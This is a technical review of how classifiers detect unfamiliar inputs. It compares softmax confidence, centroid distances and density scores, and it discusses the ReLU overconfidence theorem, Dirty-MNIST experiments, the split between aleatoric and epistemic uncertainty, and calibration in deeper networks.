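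By the same formulas, an input 3 units from its nearest boundary can have any confidence from 60% to 95%. The confidence is near the bottom of that range if many other classes are equally close, and near the top if only one is. Distance to the nearest boundary can therefore rank inputs somewhat differently from softmax when there are many classes, although low confidence always means that a boundary is near.

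### When centroid distances repeat softmax

A boundary score based on centroids seems to use different evidence, because it compares an input with the training data. Under a shared covariance matrix, much of the difference disappears. As in the Gaussian log density, the only term quadratic in *z* is the same for every class, so subtracting one class's squared distance from the other's removes it:

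$$\tfrac12\left(M_B^2-M_A^2\right)=(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\left(\mu_A^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_A-\mu_B^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_B\right).$$

The result is linear in *z*, so the points equally similar to both centroids form a flat boundary. With centroids (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), the constants cancel and half the difference is 4(*z*₁ − *z*₂). The logit gap is *z*₁ − *z*₂, so the centroid score is four times that gap. It ranks inputs in the same order as softmax, and it gives S the same value as P because it does not depend on the third number.

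The probabilities can still differ. For the activation (2.5, 1.5, 0), softmax gives class A 73%, while the Gaussian model gives it 98%. The Gaussian model's probabilities also depend on class frequencies. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* includes the logarithm of each class's share of the data in the bias. If A were three times as common as B, the Gaussian model would give Q a 75% chance of being an A, even though Q is equally similar to both centroids.

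In the example, the line between the centroids also has the same direction as the difference between the output weights, which training does not guarantee. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax, which suggests that the two boundaries were similar in their networks.

If each class has its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. If the third number had a variance of 1 in class B but still 0.25 in class A, half the difference would become 4(*z*₁ − *z*₂) − 1.5*z*₃². An otherwise typical A with a third number of 3.3 would be equally similar to both classes. S, with a third number of 9, would be far more similar to B, while softmax would still assign it to A with 98% confidence. This disagreement is a useful warning, but it arises only because S is extreme in a direction where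 the classes differ in spread.

A ratio of distances also keeps the quadratic term, which is why S has a high ratio. A centroid score therefore adds no information to softmax if it subtracts squared distances under a shared covariance and the centroids align with the output weights. Other centroid scores can add information, but part of that information is distance from the training data.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

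Tripling P's activation to get R raised softmax confidence from 0.982 to 0.999994. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up the input itself has the same effect. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input *x*, multiplying *x* by a large enough α brings the probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1.

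The proof has three steps:

1. If the set of active ReLUs stays fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants. Its logits are then *Vx* + *a*, for some matrix *V* and vector *a*. Each set of active ReLUs corresponds to a flat-sided region of input space, and there are finitely many regions.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. As α grows, α*x* therefore changes region only a limited number of times and eventually stays in one.
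3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is α(*V*ₖ − *V*ⱼ)*x* plus a constant. Unless the part multiplied by α is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit, and softmax gives the winning class a probability approaching 1.

If the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of α and the constant is zero, confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no two rows of *V* be identical in the last region. Hein and colleagues think this condition would hardly ever fail in a normally trained network. They also point out that rescaling the logits does not help, because dividing them by 10 only means that the network reaches the same confidence at α = 200 instead of α = 20.

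Euclidean distance is certain to detect the inputs on which softmax provably fails. The logit gap on these inputs grows without limit, which can happen only if the activation's length does too, and the activation then moves arbitrarily far from every centroid. A length-normalised distance has no such guarantee, because the activation may end up pointing in the same direction as a familiar class's centroid.

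Hein and colleagues also show that a softmax classifier need not be overconfident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of them, the bumps fade, the logits approach zero and the classes become equally likely. With *K* classes, every probability is within ε of 1/*K* if the distance *r* to the nearest training example satisfies

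$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\!\left(\frac{B}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and *B* is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *B* = 100, the model assigns every class a probability between 9% and 11% for an input 2.64 units from the nearest training example. In 2018, Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

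#### Ensembles and other uncertainty measures

Averaging several networks may not solve the problem, even though they could disagree about unfamiliar inputs. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles of separately trained networks and to Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. The paper increases a single feature, such as one measurement in a patient's record, rather than scaling the whole input.

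They prove that four measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as that feature grows: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the predictions across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it measures disagreement between the networks.

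The fixed value can be high. Suppose three of the five networks in an ensemble converge to a probability of 1 for class A, and the other two converge to a probability of 1 for class B. The average settles at 60% to 40%, and both entropy and mutual information settle at 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem only rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance. Disagreement between networks could still indicate an unfamiliar input. In their tests on two crescent-shaped classes, an ensemble trained to have more varied members had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty.

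The proof assumes that every logit of every network keeps changing as the feature grows. This assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots, about 6% of the points violated it. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result extends to categorical features, which cannot grow, or to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

#### The reply for images

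Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image whose brightest pixel is at half the maximum can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues think this makes the theorem much less relevant in practice. They use "far from the training data" to mean pictures of unfamiliar things, and they question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar. They argue that plots with only two input features have misled researchers, because scaling is the most obvious way to create an outlier in two dimensions and the network has few features to extract.

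They also trained a small network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns to test how it behaves across an entire bounded input space. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained digit-like features. However, the test covered only about one in 20 quadrillion possible patterns, and digit-like features in the top examples do not prove that confidence was suitably low for the rest.

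The reply limits where the theorem applies without refuting it. The theorem can still apply to sensor readings and medical measurements, which may have no fixed upper limit, although a simple range check would catch the most extreme values. For images, the theorem no longer guarantees that softmax fails, but softmax may still fail.

### Which activations each score flags

Pearce and colleagues derive the exact regions where an activation's uncertainty, measured by softmax or by a density score, is higher than that of, say, 95% of the training data. For two classes, they prove that the softmax region is only the slab between two planes parallel to the decision boundary. If the class clusters are Gaussian, the density region is everything outside the ellipsoids around the centroids.

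If the training activations in the five-point example are Gaussian, the slab extends 1.18 units on either side of the boundary, and softmax flags only activations with confidence below 84%, such as Q and T. The ellipsoids contain the activations whose squared Mahalanobis distance is at most 7.8, and R, S and T lie well outside them.

Q's squared distance of 8 puts it just outside both ellipsoids, but the exact mixture density accepts it because both classes contribute to the density. Density therefore usually, but not always, flags the points that softmax flags.

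Within 100 units of the origin, the slab makes up less than 2% of the space, while density flags nearly all of it. Networks do not spread unfamiliar inputs evenly through this space, so softmax need not miss 98% of them. Pearce and colleagues find that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter activations, and they prove that shortening an activation always lowers softmax confidence. Halving P's activation, for instance, lowers its confidence from 98% to 88%.

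The density score also has to describe the training activations correctly. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) trained a small network on two crescent-shaped classes. Entropy was high only near the boundary, as the slab result would suggest. But Mahalanobis distance described the training data badly, worse even than Euclidean distance. The paper takes this as evidence that the clusters were more complicated than Gaussians.

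#### The ideal arrangement of classes

Softmax flags a larger region if the classes are well arranged. In the ideal arrangement that Pearce and colleagues define, all weight vectors have the same length and spread out evenly, the biases are zero, and each class forms a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector. Evenly spread vectors sum to zero, which determines the angle between any two of them. For *K* vectors of length *c*,

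$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i w_i\Big\rVert^2=Kc^2+K(K-1)c^2\cos\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{-1}{K-1}.$$

The angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises the standard training loss with a penalty on large weights. They assume that the classes are Gaussian and equally common, that their centroids have a fixed length, and that the activation has at least *K* − 1 numbers. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, a tendency related to neural collapse. But when there are many classes, related ones, such as dog breeds, have weight vectors that point in somewhat similar directions.

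In the ideal arrangement, turning an activation away from its nearest weight vector always lowers softmax confidence. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes, and approximately for large numbers of classes. In other arrangements, turning it away can raise confidence. For example, with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the activation (1, 0) points along the third vector and has a confidence of 66.5%. The activation (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same length and points about 26° away from that vector, but its confidence is 70%.

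To test whether the arrangement matters in practice, they trained a small network several times on three classes of handwritten digits. In one version the network learned its output weights as usual, and in each of the others the weights were fixed in a different arrangement. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the versions with learned weights and with the ideal arrangement were good at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

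This is good evidence that the arrangement affects detection, because the experiment changed the arrangement directly while accuracy stayed the same. But the test was small, with three runs per version and only one kind of unfamiliar image. One arrangement would not train with fixed weights, so its weights had to change gradually during training.

A network can arrange its classes well and still give high confidence to inputs far from the training data, as happened in a toy problem with two input features.

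### Inputs with identical activations

Any last-layer score must be the same for two inputs with the same activation, so neither a good arrangement nor a density model helps with feature overlap.

A network can map many different inputs to the same activation. Suppose it reduces an image of 784 pixels to an activation of 16 numbers. As long as the set of active ReLUs stays the same, the image can change in at least 768 independent directions while the activation stays unchanged. Most of these changes may be harmless, but no measure computed from the activation alone can distinguish them from the harmful ones.

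Pearce and colleagues give an example of near-overlap. They trained a network on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, and gave it handwritten digits. The network consistently placed the digits among the boots, with high confidence.

Partial overlap also limits AUROC. If a share *s* of unfamiliar inputs has exactly the same distribution of activations as the familiar inputs, no score computed from those activations can do better than guessing on that share. Even if the score detects the rest perfectly, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − *s*/2, so a 20% overlap limits it to 90%. For a given network, only information outside the last layer, such as the input itself or an earlier activation, can raise this limit. Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much overlap reduces detection performance on standard image datasets.

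### An error bound that loosens as density falls

The results so far concern how scores respond to an input, not how often the network is wrong. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) connects training sample density to error. It divides the input space into the same kind of flat-sided regions that Hein and colleagues used, one for each set of active ReLUs.

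A standard inequality limits a region's expected error to its observed error plus a margin that shrinks as the region gains training examples. With no examples, the margin is infinite, and test inputs to deep networks nearly always fall in regions without any. Ji and colleagues therefore let each region borrow evidence from the others, giving more weight to those with similar sets of active ReLUs. If *P*(*h*) is the resulting density of training examples around region *h*, scaled so that all regions sum to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

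$$R^*(h)\le\hat R^*(h)+\frac{1}{P(h)}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

*N* is the number of training examples, *R̂*\* is the weighted error observed on them, and *R*\* is its expected value. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the square root is about 0.006, so the margin is 0.06 where *P*(*h*) is 0.1 and 0.6 where it is 0.01. The error rate could therefore be high where density is low, but it isn't necessarily.

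In practice, the bound is too large to limit an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Twenty ReLUs have about a million possible on-off patterns, so the average density is about one in a million and the corresponding margin is about 6,000. Real networks have far more ReLUs. Ji and colleagues use only those in the last ReLU layer and rank inputs by the logarithm of the bound.

The proof assumes a fixed network whose ReLUs divide the input space into regions, an error measure between 0 and 1, and independently drawn examples with a fixed number in each region. Independence is doubtful if the examples are the training set, because the network was fitted to them. The theorem bounds the weighted error of a region and its neighbours, which may not approach the region's own error even with unlimited data. It gives no guarantee for inputs from other sources, because it assumes data from the same source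 as the training set.

The ranking nevertheless worked well on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ji and colleagues measured how far each method's AUROC fell below that of the best method in each test. In detecting unfamiliar images, their bound fell short by 0.7 percentage points on average and softmax entropy by 2.5. Entropy was slightly better at detecting the networks' own mistakes, with a shortfall of 0.2 points compared with 0.6 for the bound.

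## Experiments that separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones

Most detection tests pool all unfamiliar inputs into one AUROC, which doesn't show whether a score missed the inputs near a class boundary or the ones far from every class. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) showed the difference with a small example in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*. They trained a classifier on two half-moon-shaped classes of points in a plane, then compared four detectors on three clusters of points that belong to neither class.

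| Detector | It flags an input if | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | the activation lies far from the mean of all training activations | Cluster A only |
| Reconstruction error | the main directions of variation within each class cannot reproduce the activation | Clusters A and B |
| Softmax confidence | no class has a high probability | Points on or near the decision boundary |
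| Neighbour labels | the nearest training examples belong to different classes | Cluster C only |

The Mahalanobis detector was at a disadvantage because this version, as Kaur and colleagues describe it, fits a single Gaussian to all the training data, and the mean of two classes lies between them. In the five-point example, such a Gaussian puts the ambiguous Q at distance 0 and the typical P at 0.94, so Q looks more familiar than P. Distance to the nearest centroid would at least rank P as more familiar than Q.

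Kaur and colleagues propose to flag an input if either kind of evidence is strong enough, that is, if

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i>\delta_a\quad\text{or}\quad \max_i q_i(z)<\delta_e .$$

Here *p* stands for the class probabilities, *q* for the density fitted to each class, and the two δs are thresholds. The experiments used a weighted sum of the two quantities instead. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar points, softmax and Mahalanobis distance together detected 62.73% of the unfamiliar ones. Neighbour labels and reconstruction error detected 95.91%, and all four detectors 99.55%. These percentages match 138, 211 and 219 out of 220 points, so the final improvement may be eight more data points detected.

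### From half-moons to photographs

On real images, which score worked better depended on the network. Kaur and colleagues trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the 34-layer network, Mahalanobis distance rejected 53% of the house numbers and softmax confidence rejected 32%. In the 50-layer network, the figures were 34% and 45%, and in a DenseNet, which has a different design, they were 84% and 39%. The house numbers were the same in all three tests, so whether an image lands near a class boundary or far from the training data depends partly on the network.

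The full combination rejected 83%, 89% and 91% in the three networks. It used ODIN, the modified softmax score from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead of plain softmax, and ODIN alone rejected 73%, 87% and 70%. The combination needed a small sample of unfamiliar images to set its weights, although Kaur and colleagues report similar results with artificially altered familiar images. On pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble some CIFAR-10 classes, the DenseNet's combined score did slightly worse than softmax alone, rejecting 32% against 34%.

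*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a small neural network to combine similar evidence. The network takes the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, the best match between the activation's direction and a class mean, and the softmax entropy. It is trained on data that include unfamiliar examples, and it outputs a single number for how likely an input is to be unfamiliar. That number is enough for rejecting inputs, but it doesn't indicate why the system rejected one.

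Kaur and colleagues call the uncertainty of points like those in cluster C aleatoric. Their two examples from CIFAR-10 are an unfamiliar picture that landed near both the cats and the frogs, and another that landed near both the aeroplanes and the cars. But a picture of a road is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. Labelled roads in the training set would remove the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition. The half-moon experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can land in different places, but it has no class of familiar, ambiguous inputs, so it cannot show whether a score confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones.

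### Adding ambiguous digits to the training data

Mukhoti and colleagues created such inputs from MNIST. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, in a four-step procedure:

1. They mixed the codes of two digits and decoded the result into an image that looks partly like each.
2. They ran several digit classifiers on the image and drew several labels from the resulting probabilities. An image between 1 and 7 can therefore appear in the training data once as a 1 and once as a 7.
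3. They used the classifiers' disagreement to filter out junk images.
4. They balanced the rest so that every class kept a wide range of ambiguity.

The result, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images. Dirty-MNIST combines them with the same number of ordinary digits. Pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST serve as the unfamiliar inputs. The third step removes many images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, so the experiment separates the two kinds of input more cleanly than real data would.

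Conflicting labels teach a network to give in-between digits a low confidence, which is correct. But clothing often gets a low confidence too. The published results give these AUROCs for distinguishing clothing from all the digits:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Density of activations |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early image classifier | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained to preserve distances between inputs | 83.0% | 99.9% |

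Pearce and colleagues cite 84.0% and 99.8% from an earlier version of the paper.

Softmax entropy performed about equally well in all three networks, while density ranged from worse than softmax to nearly perfect. A density score can only separate inputs whose activations differ, and LeNet gave many clothing images activations similar to those of digits. The comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training, since the ResNet differs from the other two networks in both.

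The 84% is the mean of the AUROCs for ordinary and ambiguous digits, which each make up half of the familiar test images. Even if every ordinary digit had lower softmax entropy than every piece of clothing, the AUROC for the ambiguous half would be 68%. That is poor but better than guessing, perhaps because some of the "ambiguous" digits are only mildly ambiguous.

The figure also depends on the mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits in the test set. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) describes a Dirty-MNIST test set with 10,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. On the same assumption, softmax entropy would score about 73% on that set with the same network, so AUROCs from the two versions are not comparable.

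Density cannot distinguish ambiguous digits from ordinary ones because their densities overlap, so Mukhoti and colleagues use softmax entropy to identify ambiguous inputs.

This division between the measures depends on Mukhoti and colleagues having put Dirty-MNIST's ambiguous digits in the training set, which made them familiar as well as ambiguous. If the network had trained only on ordinary digits, an image between a 1 and a 7 might have landed in an empty region, like a point in Kaur and colleagues' cluster C, and density might have flagged it.

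#### Does more data reduce the uncertainty?

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST to check that only the epistemic score responds to more data. As expected, the density of the test digits rose as the training set grew, while their softmax entropy stayed about the same.

The entropy result is easier to interpret than the density result because log densities depend on the scale of the activation space, which can differ between networks. Halving all 512 numbers in a ResNet-18's activation would raise every log density by 355 without making any input more familiar.

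A stronger test uses the scores to make decisions and checks whether those decisions are useful. In active learning, a system chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits, added labels for the 5 most uncertain digits in each round, retrained the network, and stopped at 300 labelled digits.

When the pool contained only ordinary digits, selection by density reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while selection by softmax entropy needed 245. When the pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, selection by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, but selection by entropy never got much above 50%, presumably because it kept choosing digits whose labels did little to improve the network.

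The second pool is extreme, and softmax already did worse in the first. Still, the experiment shows that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can do practical harm that isn't apparent from an AUROC of 84%. Similarly, with an ensemble of three networks, choosing examples by the networks' disagreement worked better than choosing them by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also rises for ambiguous inputs.

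Density and softmax entropy also diverged within single photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of a picture. In one example, density was low across a large patch that the network mislabelled, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects, where a pixel could plausibly belong to either of two things. They show only four such pictures, which illustrate the idea but don't measure how often it holds.

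### Why softmax misses unfamiliar images

Standard image datasets contain few deliberately ambiguous examples, yet softmax misses unfamiliar images there too. Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss arises in the softmax layer and how much in the activations. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on five datasets, tested each one on images from the other four, and repeated the training five times. They then divided the shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 100% by subtraction:

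1. Dividing the logits by 10 before calculating entropy prevents ties caused by rounding, and any improvement is the loss due to *saturation*.
2. Replacing the entropy with a Gaussian mixture density gives a second improvement. They attribute it to *extrapolation*, where unfamiliar activations land in regions of high confidence, and to ambiguity among the training classes.
3. They attribute whatever loss remains to feature overlap.

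Saturation cost nothing in these networks. The other results, in which small discrepancies come from rounding, were:

| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
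| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The original table has 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, evidently a misprint for 10.7. That figure is 100 minus 89.3, and it is the only value that produces the mean of 7.4. The caption also gives saturation as the dominant cause, which contradicts the table and the text.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap does more damage than extrapolation, contrary to what they consider the common view. The averages support this conclusion, but the results vary by dataset. Overlap was the larger cause of loss for the three sets of colour photographs, but it caused little loss for the two sets of simple grey images. Fashion-MNIST alone accounts for almost half of the average loss due to extrapolation and ambiguity.

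Ambiguity is in the same column as extrapolation because it makes extrapolation worse. Every training example near the boundary narrows the region in which softmax can flag an unfamiliar input. If 10% of the training examples lay exactly on the boundary, like Q, no activation could be closer to the boundary than 95% of the training data, so softmax could flag nothing at that threshold.

#### How good does the density have to be?

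The third step of the subtraction assumes that the fitted density is close to the true one. If the fit is poor, the score misses inputs that a better fit would detect, and the subtraction counts those misses as the result of overlap.

The subtraction could overstate overlap even if the density fit were perfect. Suppose all unfamiliar inputs land on one spot, which also holds 1% of the familiar inputs, and another 9% of the familiar inputs lie in sparser places. Density then has an AUROC of 90.5%, while a score designed to detect that spot would reach 99.5%. Overlap therefore lowers the best achievable AUROC by only 0.5 points, but the subtraction would attribute all 9.5 points of density's shortfall to it.

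The 7.4 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on the loss from overlap, and the 4.2 points as a lower limit on the loss from other causes. If a better score of the same activations gained another 1.6 points, the two limits would be equal. To find a good fit, Pearce and colleagues varied the number of Gaussians, the form of the covariance and the number of activations used, and found that another common density estimator did worse. But they chose the settings that gave the best AUROC, which can't be measured without unfamiliar images. An engineer without such images might get an AUROC below 92.6% from density.

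#### Networks with prior training

Pearce and colleagues repeated the measurement with EfficientNetB1, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on five smaller datasets: satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Mean AUROC was 99.5% for softmax entropy and 100.0% for density, so the density scores of the two groups being compared had no measurable overlap.

Richer activations are a plausible explanation, since a network that has learned to recognise many things is less likely to map a flower and a satellite image to the same point. But the tasks changed along with the network. Telling pets from satellite images is easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and ImageNet contains many dogs, so some of the "unfamiliar" pictures showed things the network had already learned to recognise. The experiment shows that softmax can do almost as well as density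 under good conditions, but not how much of the improvement came from the prior training.

### Can softmax entropy measure unfamiliarity?

Both groups published the first versions of their papers in 2021, and their claims seemed to contradict each other. In a version that Pearce and colleagues quote, Mukhoti and colleagues called softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate" for capturing epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues argued that softmax entropy captures it in part.

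The argument against softmax starts from the mutual information of an ensemble, which measures how much its networks disagree. If the averaged prediction has the same entropy for two inputs but the networks disagree more about one of them, the entropy of the individual predictions must be lower on average for that input. At least one network is therefore more certain about it than about the other input, even though the greater disagreement suggests it is less familiar.

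Suppose one network in a two-network ensemble classifies a shoe as a 1 with 95% confidence, and the other classifies it as a 7 with 95% confidence. For an ambiguous digit, both networks assign a probability of 50% to each class.

| Input | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Entropy of each network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
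| Clear 1, 99% in both networks | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Each network is more certain about the shoe than about the ambiguous digit, so neither could detect the shoe by its own entropy if the test included many such digits. But both are less certain about the shoe than about the clear 1. The proof doesn't apply to that comparison, because it requires the averaged predictions to have similar entropies, and those for the shoe and the clear 1 are far apart.

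Pearce and colleagues make essentially this reply. They accept that softmax mixes the two kinds of uncertainty and that individual networks vary more on unfamiliar inputs. But they expect average entropy to rise on those inputs too, which is enough to detect them when the familiar classes barely overlap. In the published results they collected, methods designed to measure uncertainty usually improved on softmax by only 1 to 5 points of AUROC, and Dirty-MNIST was one of two exceptions. They also point out that if mixing the two kinds of uncertainty makes softmax entropy useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, it should also make it useless for detecting ambiguous ones.

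In the published version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues largely accept the distinction. They write that if one kind of uncertainty is known to be low, the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is a good measure of the other, and they call a single network's softmax entropy potentially "inconsistent". They also respond to a paper in favour of softmax, evidently the one by Pearce and colleagues, by noting that density did better in that paper's own experiments, which is true for all five datasets.

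The remaining disagreement is partly about which data are typical. Mukhoti and colleagues have driving and medical diagnosis in mind, where ambiguous inputs are common. Pearce and colleagues take no position on which setting is more realistic, but suggest checking accuracy, because a highly accurate classifier's classes cannot overlap much. Low accuracy doesn't show that the classes do overlap, since the network may instead have had too few examples. Even when a system is 99% accurate, the ambiguous 1% of its inputs may arrive when an error would do the most harm.

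Even results on ordinary datasets support the claim that softmax is inconsistent. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in the standard way from five random starting points and tested them on house numbers. The AUROC of softmax entropy had a standard deviation of 3.43 points between runs, and some of the networks gave the house numbers confident labels. Pearce and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, the standard error over five runs was 1.1 points for entropy and 0.4 for density, and density varied less on four of the five datasets. So even when softmax works well on average, a particular network trained on the same data can do noticeably worse.

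### Separate scores for the two uncertainties

Dirty-MNIST is still used to test both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), which studies compressed networks with random weights, calls it the main standard for this purpose and calculates two AUROCs. One measures how well a score separates ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, and the other measures how well a score separates all digits from clothing.

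A method can get high values on both without being able to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. For example, a single score that ranked ordinary digits lowest, ambiguous digits next and clothing highest would get 100% on both. The paper also plots each input by its softmax entropy and by the mutual information between repeated predictions. Ideally, ambiguous digits spread along the entropy axis and clothing along the mutual information axis, a pattern that no single score could produce.

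Using two scores helps only if they contain different information. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) compares softmax entropy with distances to class centroids. In one example, a handwritten 6 with high entropy lies about 0.7 from the centroids of both 5 and 6, and 1.2 from all the others. These centroids are averages of softmax outputs, not of activations. A prediction split evenly between two classes is always 0.71 from the points where either class has probability 1, and 1.22 from the equivalent points for the other classes, so the distances repeat information already in the softmax probabilities.

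#### Blurred and corrupted images

A badly blurred photograph of a dog is both ambiguous and unfamiliar to a network trained only on sharp photographs. The blur destroys information that more training data cannot restore, but training on blurred examples would still help the network.

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) treats such damage as aleatoric and measures it by Mahalanobis distance from the mean activation of a set of calibration images. Mukhoti and colleagues would read a similar distance as epistemic. The paper maintains that its distance responds to corrupted inputs and not to gaps in the training data, but the five-point example makes this doubtful. R, S and T are unfamiliar but not corrupted, and all three lie farther from the mean of the familiar activations than P does. A large distance shows that an activation is unusual,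 but we need other evidence to tell whether blur or an unknown object caused it.

Softmax entropy also has trouble separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones when both are corrupted. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) compared corrupted CIFAR-10 images with corrupted house numbers, using networks that keep adjusting to the images they receive. With most adjustment methods, the house numbers did not have clearly higher entropy than the CIFAR-10 images. A method that adjusts the network in opposite directions for familiar and unfamiliar images separated the two best. Some of the other methods make predictions more confident, which may remove the low confidence that would have marked the house numbers as unfamiliar.

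## Experiments on network depth and choice of layer

In this research, "deeper" can mean that a network has more layers or that a score uses a later layer of the same network. Adding layers changes what the network learns, while using a later layer changes only which activations go into the score.

### Calibration as networks gained layers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared two CIFAR-100 classifiers, a 5-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

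These two networks differ in far more than depth, so Guo and colleagues also varied the number of layers within the ResNet design while keeping 64 filters in every layer. (A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network slides across the image.) The expected calibration error grew substantially as they added layers. It also grew when they fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters, so the effect was not specific to depth.

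Their explanation starts from the training loss, which for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In the five-point example, P has a logit gap of 4, a confidence of 98.2% and a loss of 0.018. Doubling the output weights would raise the gap to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%, and cut the loss to 0.0003. But on a test input that the network misclassifies with a gap of 4, the doubling would raise the loss from 4 to 8. A larger network can fit its training data more closely, so it can become more confident still.

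A 110-layer ResNet showed this pattern during training. After a scheduled change at epoch 250, its loss on test images fell and then began to rise as its probabilities got worse, while its error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

Depth was only one of several factors linked to calibration. Strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving the 110-layer network's calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made a 6-layer network's calibration worse. Guo and colleagues write that they cannot claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

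#### Later architectures

The 2017 trend held only in part for later networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They compared the classifiers after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out data to remove general over- or underconfidence. The larger members of most families still had a somewhat higher calibration error than the smaller ones.

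The differences between families mattered more than size. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, and changing the size of a BiT network did not close the gap. On corrupted or otherwise altered images, the effect of size reversed, and larger networks were better calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues also tested the amount of training data and the length of training separately. A 50-layer BiT network had a calibration error of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer training made networks more accurate but worse calibrated, as the 2017 explanation predicts. A 101-layer BiT network had higher errors, between 0.024 and 0.031, but its layers were also three times as wide.

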